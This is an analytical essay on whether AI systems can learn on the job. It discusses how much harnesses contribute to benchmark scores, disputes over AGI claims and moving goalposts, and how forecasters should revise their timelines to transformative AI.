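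According to the proposal, current models aren't very good at writing such notes because they have to guess what a fresh copy would not already know. The proposed training would give a model's notes to fresh copies, test the copies on similar and unrelated tasks, and reward notes that are short and useful. This is an untested sketch, and improvements in general intelligence would still have to come from the next model.

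Good evidence supports the basic idea over short periods. In Li and colleagues' text games, Kimi K3 hardly improved unless it had records of its earlier attempts. But an agent with room for 500 days of experience won't necessarily keep improving for 500 days. In Qin and colleagues' machine-learning tasks, experience gave agents a faster start but almost no advantage by the deadline. Nobody has shown that an agent with fixed weights keeps getting better at a job for six months.

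### The cost of remembering everything

In an ordinary language model, each new token draws on all the earlier tokens in the window. The computation needed to read a text therefore grows roughly with the square of its length, so reading 15 million tokens would take about 225 times as much computation as reading one million.

Memory is a problem too. Patel gives a figure of 320 kilobytes per token for Llama 3 70B, so 15 million tokens would occupy 4.8 terabytes. Nesov pointed to an Nvidia system with 72 chips and 14 terabytes of fast memory, which could hold two histories of that length. A successor expected to be in data centres by 2028 has 147 terabytes, enough for 30. Llama 3 70B is an old model, and newer designs need less memory per token.

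Aubakirova and Bornstein (2026), in *Why We Need Continual Learning*, write that agents often fail after 20 to 100 steps because their context fills up and they lose track of the task. AI companies are responding with designs that combine ordinary attention with layers whose memory stays the same size however long the text gets, so those layers have to leave things out. Tandon and colleagues' model, which compressed older text into its weights, ran fast but rarely found a passkey hidden in the text.

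None of this rules out scaffolding in general. Astra's runs were cheaper with the adapter than without it, probably because the model didn't have to work out the same things repeatedly. AVO's week of work also went far beyond 100 steps. The compute that attention requires is a reason not to keep everything in the context window, so it matters more that summaries keep the right information.

### What a summary can't carry

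Aubakirova and Bornstein, who write for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, agree that in-context learning works but think it has a limit. They imagine an infinite filing cabinet that can instantly retrieve any fact. In their view, it has learned nothing, because it never had to compress those facts. During training, a model can't store everything word for word, so it has to find patterns that help it in new situations. Developers stop this process when they release the model.

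They also argue that some knowledge doesn't fit into words, such as the visual texture that distinguishes a harmless spot on a medical scan from a tumour. This is a more precise version of Patel's saxophone argument, but it applies more to written notes than to context in general. Many models accept images, so a harness could supply fifty labelled scans instead of a description, though a model might not learn as much from seeing those scans in context as from training on them.

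External memory can also take forms other than text. Aubakirova and Bornstein describe modules that developers can attach to a model without changing its main weights, including compressed versions of the internal records the model makes as it reads. They say that with the right module, a model with 8 billion weights can match one with 109 billion on particular tasks.

The Astra results support the claim that a model's own notes lose something useful. But the adapter also summarises long conversations, and Astra scored almost 100% with it, so the summaries lost little that mattered for these games. Epoch AI's board game is better evidence for the sceptics, because an experienced player's written advice helped the models only a little. But more specific instructions helped more, so written instructions could supply part of the missing knowledge.

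Aubakirova and Bornstein also suggest that genuine discovery, such as new mathematics, may require changes to the weights, though they wrote in April that the answer was unknown. Since then, thousands of AI agents have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, with OpenAI passing useful results between them, which is a form of external memory. If the weights stayed fixed during the 88 hours this took, as they normally do when a model is in use, at least some major discoveries don't need weight updates.

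### Whose insight is it?

A more serious objection is that a harness can contain the answer. To show this, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human players' moves.

Most cases are less obvious. *ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes software whose designers knew the particular games from software with strategies for games of this kind. With either kind of software, the score partly measures how much the designers understood. According to the company blog Noqta, Chollet similarly rules out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but allows general settings available to every customer.

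ARC Prize also argues that the benefits of custom harnesses don't transfer. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the others. The Duke University harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. *ARC-AGI-3* doesn't list either game among the three the harnesses were built around, so the example shows uneven transfer more than a complete lack of it.

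Later results were better. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56% on private games its system had never seen. A system built for the competition can evidently handle new games in the same format, but this doesn't show that it could do anything else.

The objection is weaker when the model writes much of the harness itself. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a system that starts without any game-specific tools. As it plays, the model's weights stay fixed, but it writes and edits its own instructions, a memory of facts and possible rules, small programs called skills, and helpers for particular subtasks. In a separate step, after events such as a lost game or a completed level, the system rereads the record of play and corrects all four.

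With Gemini 3.1 Pro, Continual Harness scored 20.54% on the public games and cost $774. Hermes, another general harness, scored 8.25% with the same model and cost $5,674. Hermes completed 70 levels to Continual Harness's 64, but it used far more moves. Under Hermes, the model kept writing useful programs and discarding them. In Continual Harness, 62% of the moves came from skills the model had saved.

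Transformer reports that Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, thinks human-level learning requires a system to collect its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it is solving, and absorb the lessons without overwriting old ones. Continual Harness does some of this within a single game. But people designed its four-part structure and the step that corrects it, and Karten warns that misleading evidence can still get into the system's picture of a game.

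### Telling harnesses apart

The word "scaffolded" covers all of these systems, from a recording of someone else's moves to a model that writes its own tools. It is more informative to ask what the harness was made for, who supplied the knowledge in it, and how well the system performs without it.

| Harness | Made for | Source of the knowledge | Effect of removing or replacing it |
|---|---|---|---|
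| Replay of human moves | The 25 public games | People | Nothing remains of the 100% score |
| Duke harness | Three public games | Mainly people | One game falls from 97.1% to 0%; another stays at 0% |
| Continual Harness | Long interactive tasks | People designed the structure; the model writes the contents | 8.25% with Hermes in its place, compared with 20.54% |
| Provider adapter | Any long conversation | The model, through its own reasoning and summaries | 62.7% on the standard harness, compared with 99.9% |

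The replayed moves are evidence about the people who made them. Astra's 99.9% score with the adapter is good evidence about Astra, because the adapter mostly lets the model keep what it has already worked out, and the model can solve much of the test without the adapter.

One useful test of learning on the job is to remove the AI's notes. If someone deleted an AI editor's files after six months, it would be back where it was on its first day, whereas a human editor who lost a notebook would still know how to cut a scene. The loss matters less if the files have a backup, but the test shows that the learning is in the files rather than the model.

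The other kind is help that people built in for one particular job. Suppose an engineer spends six months adding rules to the AI editor's harness every time the channel's owner complains. The videos may become excellent, but the engineer did much of the learning. To find out how much, the owner of a second channel could use the same model and the general parts of the harness, without the engineer, and see whether the editor improves again.

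## Does partial progress count?

Suppose that after six months the AI editor writes titles that suit the second channel, but its cuts still come too late. People who expected it to learn will point to the titles, and those who expected it to fail may reply that titles were never the hard part, even if they didn't say so beforehand.

People have had similar arguments about AI for decades. According to Musser, as programs learned to play chess and Go and then to hold conversations, the field kept redrawing the boundary between people and machines to keep them apart. Critics call this moving the goalposts. The usual defence is that if a program can pass a test without having the ability it was meant to measure, the test was too narrow.

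Winograd schemas, a test of common sense that the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed in 2011, fit this defence well. One asks what "it" refers to in a sentence about a trophy that won't fit into a suitcase because it is too big. If "big" becomes "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. Grammar doesn't determine the answer, so the test seemed to require knowledge of how objects behave. By 2019, language models that had trained on similar questions were getting more than 90% right. They still made obvious mistakes about everyday situations, and few researchers concluded that machines had acquired common sense.

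A dispute about OpenAI's GPT models is harder to judge. In 2022, Astral Codex Ten pointed out that new versions had quickly fixed most of the flaws in Gary Marcus's published lists. Marcus agreed that the newer versions were more likely to answer any given question correctly, but saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away. He may have been right, but if a problem is supposed to remain after every fix, someone has to specify how a model without it would behave.

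Marcus has campaigned for nearly a decade for AI that uses symbolic models of the world. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra wrote such models for itself while playing ARC Prize's games. In *On Progress Toward AGI*, the forum user gleem quotes Marcus as calling this "extraordinarily vindicating". Someone who had always expected language models to develop this ability could feel just as vindicated.

A critic can change the test without changing the goal. ARC Prize released harder puzzles as models solved the old ones, and Epoch AI banned the card that Astra had exploited in its board game. Both kept their original goals and applied the changes to every model.

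### Patel's defence

In December 2025, Patel admitted that complaints about moving goalposts are often fair, but he thought it reasonable to conclude that work requires more than he had realised. Google's newest model at the time, Gemini 3, couldn't automate half of knowledge work, though he would have been certain it could if someone had shown it to him in 2020. Researchers had overcome three obstacles that once looked like the last ones (general understanding, learning from a few examples, and reasoning), and AI still couldn't completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, his standard for AGI.

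A mechanic who replaces a dead battery and finds that the car still won't start will look for a second fault. That isn't moving the goalposts, because the aim was always a car that starts. Patel can make a similar argument for naming another missing capability if AI gains the first one and still can't automate jobs.

The best reply is that someone who has been wrong three times about which obstacle is the last should be less sure the fourth time. Patel accepts that continual learning may not be the last obstacle either. It may also be solved sooner than he thought, as the others were. He estimated that human-level continual learning would take another five to ten years, but by November 2026 he expected superintelligence by 2030.

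AI may also get around an obstacle. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said that whether memory sits in the weights is a detail. He cares whether the system learns from its users and adapts to them. Two years earlier, he said, people would have insisted on very long contexts, but shorter ones with written notes had gone "unreasonably far". Patel could answer that he only wanted an editor that improves, and that notes haven't yet produced one.

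Another explanation for why AI hasn't taken more jobs is that firms are slow to adopt technology. Patel calls this "cope", because firms hire capable strangers all the time, and an AI as capable as a person would be easier to take on. This argument is persuasive for an AI that could fully replace an employee, but less so for one that can do most of a job, since a firm would have to reorganise its work to use it.

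### Cotra's ten forecasts

It's hard to revise a written forecast without anyone noticing. When The Argument reviewed predictions about AI in 2025, those that mostly reflected the writer's feelings about technology had done badly. Daniel Kokotajlo, who reviewed his old forecasts in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, recommends telling concrete stories about the future because people who argue in abstractions often talk past each other.

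The forecaster Ajeya Cotra was concrete in another way. In January 2026, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she named five tasks that AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of the year, and five harder ones with about a 20% chance. She therefore expected AI to manage about four of the first group and one of the second. Planned Obsolescence (2026) gives her scores as of 13 August:

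| Field | Easier task (80%) | Result | Harder task (20%) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon or a similar game as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Win at the card game Slay the Spire 2 about as often as a top player | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a wedding with 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a fairly coherent four-minute story with two or more characters | Close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
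| Designing games | Make a simple story game with two hours of play | Probably done | Make a ten-hour text adventure, or a visual novel, to match or beat favourites of hers | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper, from scratch, that a top journal or conference could publish | Ambiguous |

Cotra concluded that AI was progressing through her tasks 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She added that she had chosen them partly because they were easy to specify, which also tends to make tasks easier for AI.

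Even the clear results involved some judgement. Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May after months of play. In June, Claude Fable finished a related game in about 50 hours, which Cotra thought was not far from the time a child would take. She also thought Claude had learned more efficiently than a child, because she roughly estimated that a child's brain does as much computation in one second as the model does in producing 2,500 tokens.

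Cotra's standard for AI at Slay the Spire 2 changed slightly, from "a top player" in January to a top player who had practised for 50 hours in August. The second standard is probably easier to reach, but the change made no difference to the result. Agents with software built for the game had won six of ten games at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 two levels higher.

Cotra delegated much of the scoring to two AI models, Fable and OpenAI's Sol. Fable judged that an AI had probably already organised a child's party without anyone documenting it. Sol judged this doubtful, and Cotra leaned towards Sol's view. She suspected that AI could do the job if someone spent more on software and computation than a child's party is worth. At first, Fable also counted the four-minute video as done, but when Cotra asked for examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming.

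The mathematics paper was the hardest milestone to judge. By August, AI agents had found computer-checked proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and Cotra announced on X that AI had reached it. Several people replied that agents couldn't explain their research well enough to write the paper. Cotra called the result ambiguous, but she thought AI had succeeded "in spirit" because she had been thinking mainly of the mathematics.

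The ambiguity remained after the autumn's results. Two people wrote the paper on Claude's 3SUM algorithm, and OpenAI's model wrote up its own proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, but a specialist couldn't read it unaided. So one could still argue that AI had failed Cotra's test in the strict sense, weeks after Claude and Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis. A prediction about "a new theorem good enough for a top journal" would have avoided the problem.

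### Was continual learning solved in 2026?

According to Transformer, Sholto Douglas predicted that in 2026 "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way". This is harder to score than any of Cotra's predictions because Douglas didn't say who would judge whether a solution was satisfying.

Cursor began to update its programming agent from real use, ChatGPT and Claude remembered more between conversations, and leading models started to improve with practice at Epoch AI's board game. But nobody publicly showed a system that kept improving at a real job for months.

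People who work on continual learning or follow it closely still described it as unsolved. In August, Dwarkesh Podcast published Patel's list of what would change "once we have continual learning". One item suggests a practical test. If an assistant improved through months of work with a company, switching providers would be like firing an experienced employee and training a new one. Patel said nothing stopped him from starting a software project with one company's agent and finishing it with another's. In October, Sutton and Javed told Sequoia Capital they were aiming for a trillion-weight system that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, about the power a brain uses.

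With less than four weeks of the year left, Douglas's prediction looks wrong if "solved" means lasting improvement at ordinary work. He could still defend it if he counts good notes and long contexts as a solution.

Patel's forecast for the same year did better. He expected AI companies to release a broken early version of continual learning, which would be real progress, but he thought human-level learning would take much longer. He compared this with GPT-3, which showed that in-context learning worked but left a lot of room for improvement. Companies mostly sold the new features as "memory" or "real-time RL" rather than continual learning, but he was otherwise right. His forecast was also much easier to fulfill, since a modest new feature could have been enough.

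### "AGI has arrived"

Unlike Douglas, who named an ability, two of the industry's best-known executives announced AGI in September 2026 without saying what they meant by it. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Brockman said at a briefing on 3 September that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

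Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote "AGI has arrived". He had said much the same in March, citing the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw as evidence (TechSpot, 2026). Kahn (2026) noted at the time, in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, that no one could agree on what the term means.

Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive, Fortune (2026) reports. Huang clearly did, since he said in his post that OpenAI had trained Astra on 100,000 of Nvidia's chips. His incentive is a reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't show that he was wrong.

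On 10 September, AGI Society confirmed that neither man had given a definition, a test or a threshold, and assessed Astra against tests that researchers had proposed, with uneven results. By OpenAI's figures, Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. For Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, AGI Society had to rely on results from earlier GPT models.

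AGI Society also warned against adding up the achievements of different systems. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem within days of the AGI claims, but an internal model more capable than Astra found the proof, and Astra only formalised and verified it. Crediting "AI" with both the proof and Astra's skill with a spreadsheet combines abilities that no single system may have.

Brockman had come closer to stating a standard earlier in the year. StationLM's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* quotes him as expecting an uneven AGI that could still do almost "any intellectual task of how you use your computer". Astra's result on OSWorld 2.0 is impressive, but a system that fails more than a quarter of a computer-use test doesn't obviously meet that standard. People might fail some of those tasks too, so the score alone doesn't establish whether Astra meets it.

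In the Stratechery interview, before the launch, he was more cautious. He called AGI "blurry" and said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. That could well be true, but to check it, someone would have to ask people what their thresholds are.

Others doubted that the term AGI was useful at all. Information Age quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as calling it an "irrelevant marketing term". Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, agreed, but thought the term mattered to a company that needed to raise money. He was sure that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old could do but Astra couldn't. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney said that no definition of AGI was stable enough to show that Astra had reached it.

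Forrester, a research and consulting firm, accused the sceptics of moving the goalposts. It objected that Marcus had helped to write *A Definition of AGI* but now pointed to the ten tasks in his bet, some of which seem to require superintelligence. The tasks may well be too hard, but Marcus and Brundage published them in December 2024, before the definition and long before Astra, so Marcus didn't invent them to exclude Astra.

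Forrester deserves credit for publishing its criteria in August 2025, though they set a low bar. A system reaches the first of Forrester's four stages of AGI if it works effectively in one field under close supervision. By that standard, Forrester judged AGI to be here but "just barely competent". It also noted that Astra lost what it had learned in a session once the session ended. Patel's AI editor could reach this stage even if it needed retraining every morning.

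### Four ways to score an incomplete success

People who agree about what a system did may still disagree about how much credit to give it. In the trial of AI editors proposed earlier, an AI had to win at least 30 of 60 comparisons with human editors and at least 40 of 60 with a fresh copy of itself. Suppose an AI wins 27 against the human editors and 42 against the fresh copy.

An AI that wins 27 comparisons with the human editors fails to meet the threshold, but so does one that wins only seven, and a pass-or-fail verdict doesn't show the large difference between them. An AI exactly as good as the human editors could also fail by bad luck, since it would win 27 or fewer about a quarter of the time. But if both sides agree on a threshold beforehand, neither can choose a more convenient measure after seeing the votes.

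The rate of improvement is more hopeful. Suppose the previous year's model won 15 comparisons with the human editors and 33 with its fresh copy. Another year of equal progress would take the AI to 39 wins against the human editors, well above the threshold. But part of the improvement against the human editors could come from better editing skills on the first day. The rise from 33 to 42 wins against the fresh copy is better evidence about learning, because the fresh copy starts with the same skills. Two results are also very little evidence for a trend.

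*A Definition of AGI* takes a third approach, dividing the ability into parts and counting how many the system has. The AI editor might learn new software, remember a new logo and keep track of unfinished projects, but never notice that viewers are losing interest. It would score 75% for having three of the four parts, even though lacking the fourth could ruin the channel.

The result also depends on who writes the list. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight", according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*. A language model does well on the items that need only words.

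Reliability is how often a system succeeds at something it can do. Suppose the AI editor applies each of the owner's past corrections 95% of the time, and a typical video requires 20 of them. If its lapses are independent, it will complete only 36% of videos without repeating an old mistake. At 99% per correction, that rises to 82%. Cotra expected poor reliability and judgement to be a serious problem for an AI that tried to organise a wedding, where one forgotten booking can spoil the day.

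Reliability probably matters most to the channel's owner. If an editor has learned nearly everything but makes an old mistake in two videos out of three, someone still has to watch every video before it goes out.

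## How much sooner should transformative AI be expected if a missing capability appears?

Suppose that in 2027 the AI editor stops making its old mistakes and, after six months at a new channel, does as well as a human editor and much better than a fresh copy of itself. Forecasters who expect transformative AI in the 2030s might then move their dates several years earlier or hardly at all, depending on how they thought AI would become transformative.

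### An invented forecast

Nora, a hypothetical forecaster, thinks transformative AI will arrive by 2030 if and only if AI systems become reliable and can learn on the job by then. She gives reliability a probability of 0.6 and learning on the job a probability of 0.3. She treats the two as independent, so news about one doesn't change her view of the other. Her probability of transformative AI by 2030 is therefore 0.6 × 0.3, or 0.18.

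If an AI system clearly learns on the job, only reliability still stands in the way, and Nora's forecast rises to 0.6.

Real announcements will probably be less clear. A company might show an editor that improves in some ways but not in others, and Nora might think there is a 25% chance that it meets her requirement. If it doesn't, her forecast stays at 18%. Her new forecast is then 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.18, or 28.5%. The disputed milestone raises her forecast by about 10 percentage points, while a clear one would have raised it by 42.

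Omar, also invented, accepts Nora's two probabilities but is sure that AI doesn't need to learn on the job, so his forecast is 0.6 both before and after the news. If he allows a 20% chance that Nora is right about what AI needs, his forecast starts at about 0.52 (0.2 × 0.18 + 0.8 × 0.6) and rises only to 0.6.

The size of the update also depends on how surprising the capability's arrival is. If Nora had given learning a 90% chance of arriving in time, her forecast would have started at 54%, and its arrival would have added only six percentage points. She must also lower her forecast if the capability doesn't appear. If she decides in 2029 that learning has only a 5% chance of arriving in time, her forecast falls to 3%.

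Independence is the most doubtful assumption here. An AI system that learned from its mistakes would probably become more reliable as well. If the news about learning also raised Nora's probability for reliability to 0.8, her forecast would rise to 0.8 instead of 0.6.

Suppose Nora's best guesses are reliable AI in 2029, AI that learns on the job in 2033, and transformative AI one year after the later of the two, in 2034. If learning on the job arrives six years early, in 2027, she should expect transformative AI in 2030, only four years sooner, because she still expects reliable AI in 2029.

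### Does learning come before automated research?

Patel originally reasoned much as Nora does. He roughly estimated even odds of human-like learning at work by 2032. He saw no obvious way to add such learning to current models, but OpenAI's GPT-1 was only about seven years old, and another seven years seemed a long time.

He wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that solving the problem would create a "huge discontinuity" in the value of the models. Copies of one model could do many different jobs at once and combine what they learned, which people can't do. He thought such a system might quickly become a superintelligence even if nobody improved the algorithms further.

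Kokotajlo and Greenblatt expected events in a different order, according to their replies reprinted on Mowshowitz's blog thezvi. Kokotajlo gave even odds on flexible learning by the end of 2028. He expected AI to program better than any person by early 2028 and to speed up the remaining research, though he didn't claim to know how to build flexible learning.

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo helped to write, a company fine-tunes its model on new data, including data from real jobs, first every week and later every day, until a more elegant method replaces this in mid-2027. Cursor's updates every few hours resemble the earlier, clumsier fine-tuning. They were roughly what Kokotajlo expected, so they gave him little reason to change his forecast.

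Greenblatt's median for "things going crazy" was about 2032, the same year Patel gave for learning on the job. But Greenblatt expected automated AI research to come first, so they disagreed about what to watch for despite the similar dates. Slow progress on AI editors would have cast more doubt on Patel's forecast, while rapid progress in automated research would have shifted Greenblatt's more.

If Kokotajlo or Greenblatt is right, a forecaster who waits for a good AI editor before shortening their timeline will do so too late to prepare. Secrecy could leave even less time. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast, Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 but didn't release it until June. If a company waited equally long to release a system with human-like learning, outsiders would have four months less warning.

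The best argument for Patel's original order is that, like other jobs, research is learned partly through experience. Good researchers learn which experiments are worth running, partly by running bad ones. If experience keeps improving agents' final results as little as it did in Qin and colleagues' machine-learning tasks, agents might need to become better learners before they could replace human researchers.

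However, some evidence suggests that AI can accelerate research without learning as a person does, at least where someone has defined the task well. Patel reports that METR spent three months inside Anthropic and found that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI. It is still unclear whether AI can also take over the rest of the work.

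A commenter on Patel's December 2025 essay suggested that a large group of AI agents could learn even if its members couldn't. The group might notice that it lacked a skill, build practice tasks, and train new models on them. Even if it needed 1,000 times as much data as a person, it could learn faster because tens of thousands of copies would be collecting that data. The commenter admitted that this wouldn't work for every skill, since 1,000 copies can't practice in 1,000 different wars. It also wouldn't work for learning one channel owner's taste, but a company doesn't need that knowledge to automate research.

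The dispute continued in November 2026, when Kokotajlo debated Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, in Patel's episode *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Kokotajlo thought full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not in 2027. After that, he expected limitations such as AI's need for so much data to "melt away relatively quickly".

Erdil gave only a 10–20% chance that AI would set off such a long, rapid cycle of self-improvement in the next three years. He thinks there isn't enough evidence that better AI can keep speeding up research when computing power and real-world data are roughly fixed. His median for full automation is 2040, yet he expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games. That would be an impressive milestone for novel problem solving, but his forecast already includes it, so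 its arrival shouldn't change his timeline much.

### Who changed their forecasts, and why

Several forecasters shortened their timelines in 2025 and 2026. Only some of them did so because a missing ability had appeared.

| Forecaster | What they were forecasting | Earlier view | Later view | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chollet | AGI | About ten years away | About five years away (2025) | Models began to adapt to unfamiliar puzzles |
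| Kokotajlo | An automated coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 (early 2026) | Faster progress in programming |
| Eli Lifland | An automated coder | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 (early 2026) | Faster progress in programming |
| Patel | Superintelligence | At least most of a decade away | By 2030 (November 2026) | Success in mathematics, and signs that AI can automate AI research |

Chollet's change is the closest to the reasoning behind a missing-capability milestone. When reasoning models such as o3 began to solve his puzzles, the ability he considered most important had started to appear, so it made sense for him to shorten his timeline more than someone who had never thought the puzzles mattered.

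Kokotajlo and Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, were predicting when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the change in their forecasts mainly to newer data on the length of tasks that AI can complete. They had estimated that this length was doubling every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo revised that to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5.

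Kokotajlo also lowered his requirement for an automated coder. He had thought it would need to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person three years, but after seeing Claude Opus 4.6, he reduced the task length to one year. Part of the change in his forecast therefore came from this lower requirement rather than from gains in AI ability.

Later in 2026, the AI Futures Project added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers already worked twice as fast with AI, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. The gain would have to grow from 1 times normal speed to 19 times, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

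That calculation doesn't include learning on the job as a separate factor. If its absence matters, it should show up as a slower trend or in each forecaster's adjustment for what the model leaves out. One of the three forecasters thought the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%. Even if missing abilities explained that whole reduction, their arrival would add back only ten percentage points.

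Two years earlier, Patel had asked Anthropic's Dario Amodei why language models, with all their knowledge, didn't connect ideas from different fields and make discoveries. By November 2026, models were making such discoveries in mathematics, and Patel cited this as an important reason for his new forecast. His forecast therefore changed partly because a missing capability had appeared, though that capability was discovery rather than the on-the-job learning he had long written about.

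Patel now thinks AI could match the best human researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. In his reply to objections, he said he expects automated research to fit about six years of progress, equal to that between GPT-3 and GPT-6, into one year. He expects this progress to produce systems as general as people, so a capable AI video editor would come after automated research instead of before it.

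Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave a similar reason for concern. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if AI companies don't slow down. His main short-term worry, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), is that companies are increasingly automating AI development. He also thinks a system trained entirely inside a data centre could become too capable for people to compete with. If so, AI wouldn't need months of experience in ordinary jobs first.

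The next day, Häggström published *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026). He had already begun to think that enormous changes might come within months rather than years, and said the interview had pushed him further in that direction. He pointed to signs that OpenAI and Anthropic were close to AI that improves itself.

These forecasts are not all separate evidence, because some of the forecasters' agreement comes from listening to one another. Häggström was responding to Christiano, who was talking to Patel, who had spent months debating the question with other forecasters. Kokotajlo based his estimate of the programming trend partly on the opinions of Lifland and Greenblatt.

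Their dates are also hard to compare because they are for different milestones, and an automated coder is a much narrower achievement than superintelligence. The AI Futures Project's later forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, and Christiano's one-in-three estimate assumes no slowdown. So if a government halted AI development, transformative AI could arrive later without showing that either forecast was wrong.

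### Why the change might be small

By December 2025, Patel expected continual learning to arrive more gradually than his phrase "huge discontinuity" might suggest. He thought one company would make some initial progress and others would soon copy and improve it. He also expected diminishing returns. The first 1,000 AI consultants might each learn a lot from their work, but the millionth would rarely see anything the others had missed. If learning comes in stages like this, the first product to offer it is a reason to expect transformative AI only slightly sooner, even if the finished ability would justify a large change.

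Progress might still be sudden. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin gives a lot of weight to longer timelines. But in a reply quoted by thezvi, he said this limitation looked like the kind that lasts until someone discovers a "magic trick", as researchers did when they trained models to reason step by step. Someone who considers learning the last major obstacle should therefore assign some probability to it being solved within a year.

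Another obstacle may also appear, as one did after each of the three advances that once seemed to Patel like the last one needed.

The same milestone could justify a bigger change to the forecast if it came early. Patel noted in June 2025 that the computation used to train leading models was growing more than fourfold a year, and argued that this couldn't continue beyond 2030. At fourfold growth, a method discovered in 2028 would have 16 times as much computation available two years later, whereas one discovered in 2034 might have to wait much longer for whatever else it needed.

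The ability may also be narrow. A system might learn quickly from software tests but not from a channel owner's vague complaints. This could still speed up AI research, so it might justify a large change in Greenblatt's forecast but only a small one for someone who thinks transformation requires AI to do most ordinary jobs. Narrow learning could also speed up AI progress indirectly if customers paid more for it and companies spent the money on computing.

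Finally, continual learning may be too expensive for most people to use. A model runs efficiently when thousands of requests share the same weights. For DeepSeek V3, the Dwarkesh Podcast puts the optimal number at more than 2,400 at once. Serving one user with private weights might take over 100 times as much computation for the same work. The problem would be much smaller if a model could store what it learned in a few extra weights or in notes.

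Large companies could avoid most of this cost by sharing one set of weights among thousands of employees and agents. According to *Are we in a continual learning overhang*, businesses would also be among the first customers, since some already pay a senior engineer more than $200,000 a year. Suppose an ordinary AI editor costs $1,000 a year to run and a private one that learns costs $100,000. A film studio might buy the private one at once, while a small video channel would probably keep its human editor until the price fell.
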